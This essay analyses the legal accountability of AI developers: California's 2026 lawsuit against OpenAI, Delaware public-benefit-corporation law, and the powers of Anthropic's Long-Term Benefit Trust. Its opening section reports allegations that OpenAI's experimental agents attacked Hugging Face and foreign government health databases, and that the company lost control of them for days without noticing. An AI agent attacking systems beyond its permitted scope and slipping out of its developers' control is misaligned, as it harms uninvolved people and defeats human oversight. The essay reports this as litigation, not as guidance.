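Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, six months after the verdict, but he didn't base the case on the company's charitable mission. The first page of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a section of the state's civil code on public nuisances, neither of which is charity law. The California Attorney General introduces the case without mentioning OpenAI's mission or the memorandum of 2025. The same two legal grounds appear in news reports, including *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) and *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

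The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI gave misleading assurances about its testing and deliberately omitted safeguards from its experimental models that it builds into released products. According to the complaint, the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

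A public nuisance is something that endangers or obstructs a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that OpenAI's testing qualifies because it threatens anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked foreign government databases containing sensitive health information about people who may never have heard of OpenAI.

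Nuisance law can substantially help people who bought nothing from the defendant. In 2019 three companies agreed to pay $305 million to settle a California lead paint case, and the money went to local governments to make homes safer. In OpenAI's case the main benefit would be safer testing. Bonta represents only the people of California, but safer testing would protect patients abroad too.

OpenAI says the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It says it has published a technical report and an independent report, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that it has ignored the problem since July, but it does less to answer the claim that it misled the public before the attack.

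Bonta had earlier suggested that he might enforce the mission itself. In September 2025, he and Jennings, his Delaware counterpart, wrote to OpenAI about deaths linked to chatbots. They said that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce this, according to Value the Markets' *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. The 2026 complaint alleges that the company "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". If true, this could also support a claim that the Foundation's directors neglected their duty to the mission.

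The state has good reasons to avoid that claim. It would have to show that the directors breached their duties, and judges usually defer to decisions that directors make in good faith. Misleading statements are easier to prove and can bring penalties, whereas a charity case would mainly return money to the Foundation, which is itself a defendant.

Fines are an awkward penalty because any fine the Foundation pays comes out of money meant for charity. A fine on OpenAI Group PBC hurts the Foundation less, but the Foundation owns roughly a quarter of the company, so a $100 million fine would still reduce the value of its stake by about $25 million.

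The laws cited in Bonta's complaint also limit what the case can achieve. Suppose OpenAI tested its models perfectly and described them honestly, but withdrew them from every poor country. It would have deceived and endangered nobody, so neither law would be of much use. That would leave only the difficult charity case against the Foundation's directors.

Other states have also relied on consumer protection. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and the Florida Attorney General wants to hold Altman personally liable. At least eight states had sued over harm from ChatGPT by November, according to Boone. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a demand by 15 states for more information about the July attack. These states can protect their own residents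 without special authority over OpenAI's nonprofit.

Delaware does have that authority, and Jennings has begun to investigate. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that her office served OpenAI with a subpoena about a year after she allowed the restructuring to go ahead. A subpoena only demands information, but if she sued, she could rely on the conditions OpenAI accepted in 2025 or on the duties its nonprofit's directors owe under Delaware law, and a judge might finally have to decide what the mission requires.

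## What does public-benefit-corporation status require?

Charity law protects the OpenAI Foundation's assets, but it does not govern OpenAI Group PBC or any part of Anthropic. Delaware's rules for PBCs, which take up eight short sections of its General Corporation Law, require directors to consider the public but leave them almost free to decide as they like.

### The stated benefit and the balancing duty

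Under section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC's certificate of incorporation must name at least one specific public benefit. Almost anything qualifies, because the definition covers any positive effect, or any reduction of a negative one, on at least one category of people, communities or interests other than shareholders as such. The benefit doesn't have to be large or reach anyone poor, so a company could promise to teach chess to children in Wilmington.

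Anthropic chose about the broadest public benefit available, the responsible development of AI for the long-term good of humanity. This goal is much harder to fail than one like providing chess lessons, even though it sounds more demanding, because anyone can count the lessons.

Section 365(a) requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the stated benefit. It does not assign weights to these or define "materially affected". An illustrator in Manila who loses her clients to an AI model probably qualifies, but the farmer in Malawi may not if the company has never offered her anything. Her interests would then count only through the stated benefit, as a member of humanity.

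Under Section 365(b), a director has no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. The directors owe the balancing duty to the corporation and its shareholders. The farmer is therefore worse off than under charity law, because a PBC's directors owe her no duty that anyone could enforce on her behalf. The OpenAI Foundation's directors do owe duties to the public, although she can't enforce them.

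### A report that the board writes about itself

A PBC must send its shareholders a statement at least every two years about its public benefit and the people it affects. Section 366 requires the statement to include the objectives the board has set, the standards the board has chosen to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and the board's own assessment of how well the company did.

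The choice of standard can determine whether someone like the farmer appears in the report at all. Anthropic would count her if it measured how many people in low-income countries use its models, but if it measured published safety research, it could report excellent progress without counting her.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, doubts that AI companies are well placed to choose. She told the Associated Press that Silicon Valley has "echo chambers" where people sincerely believe their work is good for humanity, and that someone immersed in them might not ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit (ABC News). Her worry applies even to an honest board, because a company that thinks AI will cure cancer can treat speeding up almost any product launch as a public benefit.

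A PBC can promise in its certificate or bylaws to publish the statement, issue it more often or submit to an outside standard, but the law requires none of this. OpenAI has promised California that it will publish a report every year. Anthropic's statement is also unlikely to stay private, because the company is listed on the stock market and anyone who buys a share is entitled to the statement.

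### The first ruling on directors' duties in a change of control

Delaware has had PBCs since 2013, but its Court of Chancery, which hears most disputes about Delaware companies, first ruled on PBC directors' duties in a change of control on 29 July 2026. The case concerned MPower Financing, which lends to international students. In January 2025, MPower was about to break an agreement with its lenders to keep at least $17 million in cash. Two of those lenders, investment firms that already owned about a quarter of MPower's stock, offered $20 million. In return, they wanted the right to convert almost $109 million of debt into shares, eventually at $2.25 each. MPower's previous funding round, in 2021, had valued the shares at $15.50.

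The deal would raise the two firms' stake to nearly 85%. Shareholders who together owned more than half of the stock objected and asked for a vote. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal without a shareholder vote, and some of the shareholders sued.

When directors of an ordinary Delaware company sell control of it, they must seek the best price reasonably available for shareholders, a rule known as *Revlon* after a 1986 case. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, the judge, Cook (2026), held that PBC directors have no such duty, because seeking only the best price would contradict their balancing duty. He left open whether courts should examine these sales more closely than everyday decisions, because section 365(b) protected the committee either way.

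Section 365(b) treats directors as having met their duties if their decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition is very easy to meet. Cook likened it to the test for corporate waste, which a company fails only if it gets nothing for what it gives. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes the provision as a statutory version of the business judgment rule, the deference that judges normally show to business decisions. A PBC's directors have more to consider than other directors, but a court won't necessarily judge their conclusions more strictly.

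The condition that directors be "informed" could matter more. Cook reasoned that directors have to inform themselves about all three interests, so plaintiffs can't defeat the protection by complaining only about money. MPower's shareholders had done that, arguing that the committee should have searched harder for a better deal. One shareholder was the Educational Testing Service, the nonprofit behind the TOEFL English test, but the complaint did not allege that the committee had neglected the students. The shareholders later argued that the committee had not balanced the three interests at all, but it was too late to add that claim. They had also never asked to inspect the company's records, which might have supported the claim.

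Greco and Guarnera now advise boards to record in their minutes that they considered each of the three interests. The balancing duty's most dependable effect for people who own no shares is that someone at the meeting has to mention their interests.

### Spending $1 billion on people who cannot pay

Suppose Anthropic's managers propose to offer its best model free in low-income countries, at a total cost of $1 billion. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and made an operating loss of $1.26 billion, according to a company filing cited in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026). The programme would have cost 3% of that revenue and increased the loss by about 80%.

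Anthropic's board could approve a programme that gives free access to people who can't pay. Directors of an ordinary company may help outsiders only to increase long-term shareholder value, so they would have to present the programme as marketing. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors could say openly that they wanted to benefit those people. A shareholder might sue and call the giveaway waste, since the users would pay nothing. The claim would probably fail, because producing a public benefit is one of such a corporation's purposes and Anthropic would also gain users and goodwill.

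The board could also reject the programme. It might conclude that $1 billion would protect more people if Anthropic spent it on safety research, or that a company already losing money should not lose more. It could accept that the programme would do a lot of good and still decide that the cost to shareholders was too high. Anthropic's stated benefit does not mention price or access, and the word "long-term" gives the board a reason to put off almost any expense.

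The directors would be at risk only if they handled the decision badly. If they rejected the programme after reading only a revenue forecast, they would struggle to show that they were informed about the other two interests. A director who owned a rival AI service in one of the countries would not be disinterested. Under section 365(c), however, owning Anthropic stock does not by itself create a conflict when balancing the three interests, unless it would also do so in an ordinary company. So a director with a large holding of Anthropic stock could normally vote on whether to spend the $1 billion.

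OpenAI's directors would have the same freedom, since their extra duty to consider only the mission applies to safety and security.

### Who can sue, and what they could win

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own together at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange and worth more than $100 million, shares worth $2 million are enough. Ordinary Delaware companies have no minimum for shareholders who sue on the company's behalf, according to an online casebook from H2O.

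| Company | Minimum for a lawsuit over balancing or, in an ordinary company, on the company's behalf | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Delaware company | None | One share |
| OpenAI, unlisted and valued at $852 billion | 2% | About $17 billion of stock |
| Anthropic, if it were unlisted and worth $1 trillion | 2% | $20 billion of stock |
| Anthropic, listed | $2 million | About 24,100 shares at $83 |

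At the $83 offer price, shareholders would need 24,097 Anthropic shares to meet the $2 million threshold for suing. Anthropic and its existing holders offered 980 million shares in the sale, about 40,000 times as many. A hundred people with 241 shares each could bring the case together. The number needed changes with the share price because the shares must be worth $2 million on the day the lawsuit begins.

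The listing therefore allowed far more people to sue. A campaign group with $2 million could buy enough shares to bring a case and would still own them afterwards, so it would risk its legal fees and a fall in the share price. But it would have to plan ahead, because a shareholder who sues on a company's behalf must normally have owned stock when the directors made the decision being challenged.

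Even if the group won, its remedy would be limited. A court might block a transaction or order the board to reconsider. If Anthropic's directors had never considered low-income countries, they would have to do so, but they could then refuse the group again.

Directors are unlikely to owe damages for failing to balance the interests the statute lists. Delaware lets a company protect its directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyal ones or ones made in bad faith. Under section 365(c), a director without a conflict of interest who fails to balance those interests has been neither disloyal nor in bad faith, unless the company's certificate of incorporation says otherwise. Founders who wanted a stricter duty could write one into the certificate.

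Large shareholders have a reason not to demand the free programme, since an investor with 5% of Anthropic would bear about $50 million of the cost. Someone with $2 million of stock in a company worth $1 trillion would bear only about $2,000 through the fall in the value of their shares. Legal fees would deter them more than that loss, because a case could easily cost more than $2,000 and would produce no damages to pay the lawyers.

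A shareholder who thinks the board is too generous has the same right to sue, and a clearer motive.

An index fund that owns part of nearly every listed company could lose more from a cyberattack that spreads through the economy than it gains from Anthropic's growth. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), the Court of Chancery rejected the argument that directors of Meta, an ordinary corporation, had to protect diversified investors from losses elsewhere in their portfolios. PBC directors do have to consider harm to people outside the company, so such a fund might have both a reason and a right to sue over a dangerous model, but it would have little reason to sue over a farmer in Malawi's lack of access to a safe one.

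### Evidence from other companies

Anthropic's listing was expected to make it the most valuable PBC, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). The few others on the stock market are much smaller. ABC News names the software maker Veeva Systems, the insurer Lemonade, and the glasses seller Warby Parker.

Veeva went public as an ordinary company in 2013 and became a PBC in 2021, so a company can adopt the status after it has public shareholders. Warby Parker and Lemonade both help people who may never buy from them. Warby Parker distributes a pair of glasses to someone in need for every pair it sells, and Lemonade gives some of the premiums left over after claims to charities that its customers choose. PBC status may make such a programme easier to defend, but it evidently didn't prompt Warby Parker's, which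 began in 2010, three years before Delaware had PBCs.

We can also learn little from these companies about how Anthropic would behave under pressure. Basic glasses are cheap, and giving them away is good advertising. Kreps told the Associated Press that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly". She wondered whether American developers would loosen their models' safeguards if they were losing customers to Chinese models that answer anything.

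Researchers also have little evidence to work with. Haskell Murray, a law professor, found in 2015 that the large majority of the benefit corporations he checked in several other states had not published the reports required of them. Lévesque compares Google, an ordinary company, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market", resolving conflicts in favour of financial interests.

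A comparison of three companies can't isolate the effect of their legal form, especially when all three need enormous amounts of money for computing power. It also can't show how much worse OpenAI or Anthropic might have behaved as ordinary companies. Still, PBC status is supposed to help directors resist this kind of financial pressure, and Lévesque found no sign that it had been strong enough to do so.

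### How a company stops being a PBC

Until 2020, giving up PBC status was harder because it required the approval of two thirds of the voting shares, under a section listed in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017). The Delaware General Assembly's original act also let some shareholders who opposed their company's conversion into a PBC have a court value their shares and make the company buy them out. It gave the intended beneficiaries no comparable protection if the company later gave up the status.

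The current section 363 only bars nonprofits without stock from merging with PBCs. It did not prevent OpenAI's nonprofit from exchanging its old rights for shares. Since the special vote is no longer required, a company can drop PBC status through the ordinary process for amending its certificate. The board proposes the amendment, and holders of a majority of the voting shares must approve it, unless the certificate requires more. A company can also keep the status and rewrite its stated benefit, as Anthropic did after 2021.

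Anthropic's co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Those votes could pass an ordinary amendment, but only if the board proposed it, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. At OpenAI, the Foundation would have to approve any change to the article that contains the mission.

xAI gave up its public-benefit-corporation status in May 2024, and almost no one noticed. In May 2025, Musk's lawyer was still describing xAI as a public benefit corporation in court filings against OpenAI. Nevada, unlike Delaware, required a public report, but xAI never published one, according to a Dailymotion video summarizing CNBC's reporting. xAI held the status so briefly that it may not have missed many reports.

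Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, found the change in Nevada's records and accused xAI of using the status for publicity and then abandoning it. The records don't reveal xAI's motives, but they show that a private company under one person's control can drop its duty to the public without announcing it. Anthropic could not give up the status as quietly, because a listed company has to tell its shareholders what they are voting on.

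### Is the status worth having?

The best argument for PBC status is that it gives well-meaning directors legal protection. If Anthropic's board held back a profitable model because it was dangerous, shareholders would struggle to win a lawsuit over the lost revenue. The board of an ordinary corporation could usually defend the same decision as good for the company's reputation, so PBC status helps most when a decision clearly costs shareholders money, even in the long run.

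A takeover bid is the clearest example. In Morrison Foerster's *Do public benefit corporations live up to the hype* (2024), the firm's lawyer Susan Mac Cormac argues that a PBC's board can refuse a higher bid, "and in many cases must", if the bidder would not maintain the public benefit. The *Drakes Landing* ruling supports her claim that the board can refuse, but it is more doubtful that the board must. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) summarises the ruling as meaning that directors "can and must balance" the three interests, which is not the same as having to refuse. If a board accepted the higher bid after considering everyone affected, only a shareholder could challenge the decision, and few shareholders would sue to stop a sale that pays them more.

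MPower's directors used the same protection to give control to two lenders over the objections of most of the existing owners. The deal may well have saved the company, but the case shows that section 365(b) protects whichever choice the board makes, so a board that sold an AI developer to a careless buyer could rely on it too. Resistance to takeovers is also a smaller benefit to Anthropic and OpenAI than it sounds, because the founders' votes and the Foundation's power to appoint directors already make a hostile bid very difficult.

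Critics object that the status leaves directors accountable to almost no one. ABC News reported that shareholders tend to dislike it because it shifts power from them to the board. The public gains none of that power. A director can defend a decision to investors by citing the mission, and to everyone else by citing the need to stay profitable. Neither group can easily prove the director wrong when the promised benefit is as hard to measure as humanity's long-term good.

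*Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, argues that the greater threat to a private AI company's mission may come from the groups around it rather than from its shareholders. In 2023, OpenAI's board yielded to pressure from employees and Microsoft, not to a shareholder lawsuit, so protection from such lawsuits would not have helped the board.

Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, expects publicity to provide some of the accountability that the PBC statute doesn't. He told the Associated Press that a listed Anthropic will face constant questions from investors, and that the incentive to answer them could be as powerful as anything in its corporate structure. That may be true of safety, since a serious accident would hurt the share price. Investors have much less reason to ask how many people in Malawi can use the product. In an op-ed published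 before the listing, *Berkeley Law professor: Anthropic's IPO puts AI accountability to the test*, Gadinis (2026) argued that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery". The PBC statute provides very little, and Anthropic has added mainly a trust with the power to choose directors.

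## What can Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust make the company do?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot order Anthropic to do anything. Its trustees can elect and dismiss four of the company's seven directors, ask for information and give advice. If they want Anthropic to delay a model or give it away in poor countries, they have to find directors who agree with them. Anthropic's founders can get rid of the trust if enough other voters support them.

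### The design from 2023

Anthropic first wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into its investment documents in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic used the time to turn it into a trust. Being a public benefit corporation still left Anthropic's directors answerable only to shareholders, and the company wanted most of them to answer to people with no financial stake in it.

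The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, with five trustees who have no financial interest in Anthropic. Its purpose is the same as the company's, and the trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic balances profit and public benefit responsibly. A trustee who advocated only for the public and ignored investors completely would therefore be failing at the job.

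The trust gets its power from special Class T shares, which elect directors but had almost no claim on Anthropic's money even at the start. At first the trust could elect one of five directors. That number would rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money, giving the trust a majority within four years. Anthropic justified the gradual increase by arguing that a young company often works best with few people to consult. It also wanted time to correct mistakes in what it called an experiment.

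Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their successors to one-year terms. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three of the lawyers who designed the trust for Anthropic, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive before electing anyone.

The lawyers also say that the trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, though Anthropic may refuse for reasons such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense. They add that the trustees get advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post about the certificate of incorporation then in force, lists transferring a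 sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares among these actions. Notice doesn't let the trustees veto an action, but it gives them time to talk to the directors, or replace them, before the board acts.

### Five kinds of share

Investors bought 1.127 billion shares in Anthropic's public offering, which closed on 20 November 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). All were Class A, one of the five kinds of common stock that Anthropic describes in its prospectus.

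| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, with one vote a share but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which has the only share | General matters, with 50.1% of the total | No |
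| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The trust, which has the only share | The election and removal of four of the seven directors | No |

The Class F share has no fixed number of votes. If there are A votes in Class A, the founders' share has:

A × 0.501 / 0.499

This is about 1.004 votes for every Class A vote, so Anthropic can sell any amount of stock without reducing the founders' share of the vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. On his figures, the seven together own roughly a tenth of the company. If they keep their pledges to give away 80% of that, they will own about 2% and still control the general vote. Giving shares away also doesn't always mean giving up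 the votes. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found in documents attached to the prospectus that two charities holding Anthropic stock have irrevocably assigned their votes to the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

The founders normally decide by majority how to vote the Class F share. If most of them can't agree, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A proposal that won 60% of the Class A votes would get 60% of the Class F votes, so ordinary shareholders would decide the outcome. The share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

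The founders control the general vote, which fills three seats on the board, and the trust fills the other four. But *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) points out that one of the trust's four seats requires an additional approval. The trustees can therefore fill only three seats on their own, the same number as the founders. If nobody could agree on who should fill the fourth seat, the board might split evenly.

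After the offering, but before the underwriters bought their extra shares, Amazon owned 14.6% of the stock and Google owned 13.4%. They are two of the largest outside investors, but both hold Class N stock, so they have no say in general votes. Companies like these can influence Anthropic in other ways. Rijo reports that Google can make up to $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. Zinner notes that suppliers have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw on their financing, but adds that this does not show anyone has used those rights to pressure the company.

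### Who can remove the trust

Under Delaware law, a class of shares normally gets its own vote on any change to the certificate that would weaken its rights, so the founders can't use their 50.1% to delete the trust's share from the certificate. The risk to the trust comes from the separate rules for amending or ending it, which Anthropic included from the start.

| Period | What the change does | Who has to agree | Trustees' consent needed? |
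|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 design | Amends the trust or its rights | Trustees and shareholders | Yes |
| 2023 design, until the trust could elect most of the board | Amends the trust or its rights | Trustees and directors | Yes |
| 2023 design | Amends the trust or its rights | A supermajority of shareholders, growing over time | No |
| Certificate in force in October 2026 | Turns the trust's share into ordinary stock | Trustees and supermajorities of several classes of shareholder | Yes |
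| Since the listing, according to NPR | Dissolves the trust | All seven co-founders and a majority of shareholder votes | No |

When Anthropic announced the trust, it mentioned only "sufficiently large supermajorities" and gave no percentages. loops found no override in the certificate before the listing and concluded that it had to be in the trust's own documents.

Published accounts of the present rule differ. Under the rule as NPR describes it, seven founders who agree already meet both conditions if their 50.1% counts towards the majority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, understands the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That would fit Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), a September article that described the planned employee shares as tie-breakers on some corporate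 issues.

If the employees do have the deciding votes, they are a weak safeguard. Many of them own ordinary stock as well, and cautious decisions by the trust could lower that stock's value. In 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with Sam Altman against the board that had dismissed him. Anthropic's employees may care more about safety, but they would still be choosing between their leaders and four or five part-time trustees.

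The change has made the trust safer from investors. Under the 2023 rule, enough shareholders could combine against trustees who were costing them money. Under the rule NPR describes, they also need all seven founders, so any one founder could block them. But the trustees are most likely to have a serious dispute with Anthropic's management, which two of the founders lead. If all seven founders sided with management, the trust would lose its main protection.

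### Who can enforce the trust agreement

According to Morley and colleagues, the agreement lets Anthropic enforce the trust in court, for example if a trustee took a bribe or the trustees stopped electing directors. Groups of shareholders who have held enough of Anthropic's stock for long enough can also do so.

Neither the company nor its shareholders are well placed to act for the public. The board normally decides whether a company sues, and the trust elects most of Anthropic's board. Shareholders might sue if the trustees neglected profits, but they would have little reason to sue on behalf of the farmer in Malawi. She can't sue, and the attorney general, who enforces charitable trusts, is unlikely to help her, since Delaware's statute on purpose trusts covers noncharitable purposes.

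Outsiders could not read the trust agreement for more than three years, and loops was still asking Anthropic to publish it on 7 October 2026. Rijo's list of the exhibits to Anthropic's prospectus shows that the company attached the trust and founder agreements less than three weeks later. The list does not mention the Voting Agreement, which loops suspected might restrict the trust's choice of directors, although private companies' voting agreements usually end when the companies go public.

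The published agreement does not show how the trustees use it. The trust has no general duty to make public filings, so outsiders don't normally learn which notices the trustees receive, what information Anthropic withholds from them or what they advise. In October the Swiss magazine Bilanz still called the trust opaque in *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), its German version of a Wall Street Journal report.

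### Delaying a profitable release

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a new model in two weeks, and the trustees believe it needs three more months of safety testing. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. If the model would raise revenue by a tenth, a three-month delay would cost Anthropic about $1.7 billion, and perhaps some of the funding that depends on revenue.

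The trustees first have to find out about the problem. They can request the test results, but Anthropic may not have to give them advance notice of an ordinary release. If they don't know that a test went badly, they may not know what to ask for.

The trustees can advise the executives to delay a release. The executives can ignore this advice, because Anthropic's prospectus expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). OpenAI's safety committee has much more direct power, since it can halt a release itself.

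The trustees could then try to persuade the directors. A majority of the board could order the delay, and could dismiss the chief executive if he refused. But the trustees can't tell directors how to vote, even those they elected, because each director has to use their own judgement about what is best for the company. A director might reasonably conclude that the tests were good enough, or that a delay would let a less careful rival take the market.

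If persuasion fails, the trustees can dismiss their four directors and elect others, subject to the extra approval for one seat. This is their real power, but using it takes time. The trustees have to find candidates who are free to serve at short notice, have no conflicts of interest and know enough about AI to overrule the company's own experts. The new directors would then need time to study the evidence, since Delaware law protects their decision only if they are informed. Two weeks is a short time to do all this. If the company released the model first, the new board could still withdraw it from sale, but it couldn't undo any harm the model had already done.

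The trustees could act sooner by warning that they would replace directors who approved unsafe releases. Anthropic had this kind of influence in mind in 2023, when it wrote that the trust could ensure leaders had an incentive to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks. Directors who expect to lose their seats over a reckless decision may insist on more testing unprompted. Bilanz describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, and the threat of removing directors is probably the trust's most realistic way to do so.

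The founders could still resist a determined board by trying to dissolve the trust or threatening to leave with much of the staff. The trustees would have to judge whether a three-month delay was worth that conflict.

### Giving the model away in poor countries

The trustees' power takes time to use, so it would be better suited to the $1 billion programme of free access in low-income countries than to an urgent delay. They could spend a year or two electing directors who wanted such a programme, and PBC law would protect those directors if they approved it. Some of the people already involved have relevant experience. Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which works to get medicines to people in poorer countries. The trust also elected Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, who has worked in global health.

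Yet the trustees have no duty to pursue free access. They have to ensure a responsible balance, and a company that keeps charging for its product could easily meet that test. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it did not expect the trust to intervene in its "ordinary commercial strategy", which normally includes prices. It expected the trustees to focus on extreme events and long-range questions. Trustees who dismissed directors over the price of a subscription in Malawi would probably be within their legal powers, but they would be going against the understanding on which Anthropic set up the trust.

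The trustees can complain in public. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) has a chapter titled "AI's benefits are shared by everyone" and ends with a commentary from the trust. The company says it will publish such a report every year. If the next one left out people who cannot pay, the trustees could say so in their commentary, and journalists and investors would read it.

The report also describes work that reaches people who may never buy anything from Anthropic. In Burkina Faso, a team working with the International Rescue Committee used Anthropic's model, Claude, to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards, which revealed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. Anthropic also says that Claude helped the World Health Organization's Africa office finish its report on an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in under an hour, instead of as much as a day. Patients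 could benefit a great deal from such work. But Anthropic chose these projects as examples of its own success, and the trust agreement would not stop it from ending its support.

### What the trustees have done so far

The trust gained the right to elect four of the seven directors in February 2026, according to Zinner, more than a year before the deadline Anthropic had set. By then it had elected Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. It also elected Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft. When Narasimhan joined them in April, the directors it had elected became a majority of the board.

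The majority lasted only a few weeks. Kreps resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on 7 October, according to loops. This left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The certificate then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties, so for more than four months he had the deciding vote on a board that the trust was supposed to control. Electing directors is the trust's most important job, though there may have been a good reason for the delay, such as a long search or the extra approval that one seat requires.

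The trustees have also changed often. Of the original five, only Shah remained in October. Those who left include Paul Christiano, now a director of the OpenAI Foundation. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, joined later and had also left by October. When he joined, Anthropic described the trustees' role as both choosing directors and advising the company. Short terms make it easier to replace a trustee who is performing badly, but a trustee who leaves after a year or two has barely had time to learn how the company works.

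The other three trustees in October were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, who had joined only that month (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The fifth seat was vacant. All three are eminent and have no obvious reason to do what the founders want. But none of them made their name in AI safety, which Anthropic lists first among the kinds of expertise the trust is supposed to have. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

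When Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment in July, it described the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. Outsiders have little evidence of how that check has worked for particular models, whereas OpenAI's safety committee is at least known to have asked for delays. In the month the trust gained the right to elect a majority of directors, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The trustees may have agreed with that decision or argued against it in private, but the prospect of their choosing most of the board did not prevent it.

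### Is the trust powerless?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post by AI Lab Watch on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had kept the details secret. It concluded that the company had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

Part of this criticism is now out of date. Anthropic has filed the trust agreement, and Amazon and Google hold stock that doesn't normally vote. The trust has also elected directors, which is a real power even if others can take it away. But the main objection applies equally to the founders, who could remove that power with other voters' support and without the trustees' consent.

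Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, has compared this sort of arrangement with Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed that an independent board, which chose its own members, would protect the brand's social mission. Unilever kept control of finances and operations. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories, and a year later Unilever sold the brand's Israeli business to a local company that continued the sales. The independent board sued, but a judge refused to block the deal and they settled. In 2025 Ben & Jerry's accused Unilever of removing the brand's chief executive because of its political activism.

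Unilever's promise made Ben & Jerry's independent board responsible for the social mission but gave it no power over the people who ran the business. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, can choose most of the company's directors but have no authority of their own over any subject. Their power is probably more useful, because Anthropic's board can dismiss a chief executive who defies it, whereas Ben & Jerry's board could only go to court. The history of Ben & Jerry's is still a warning to the trustees, because the conflict became serious only when the mission began to lose Unilever money and customers, more than twenty years after the sale.

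According to Fortune (2026), Fried's paper rates Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust, not because the structure has resolved the conflict between mission and money. Fortune calls this investor power a "kill switch", and it is the same feature that makes the trust look powerless to AI Lab Watch.

The lawyers who designed the trust defend the override on similar grounds. Morley and colleagues call it "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees' actions, needed because the trust was so new. Trustees who choose their own successors can make bad choices for years, and no voter can remove them. They might elect incompetent directors or come under the influence of a competitor or a government.

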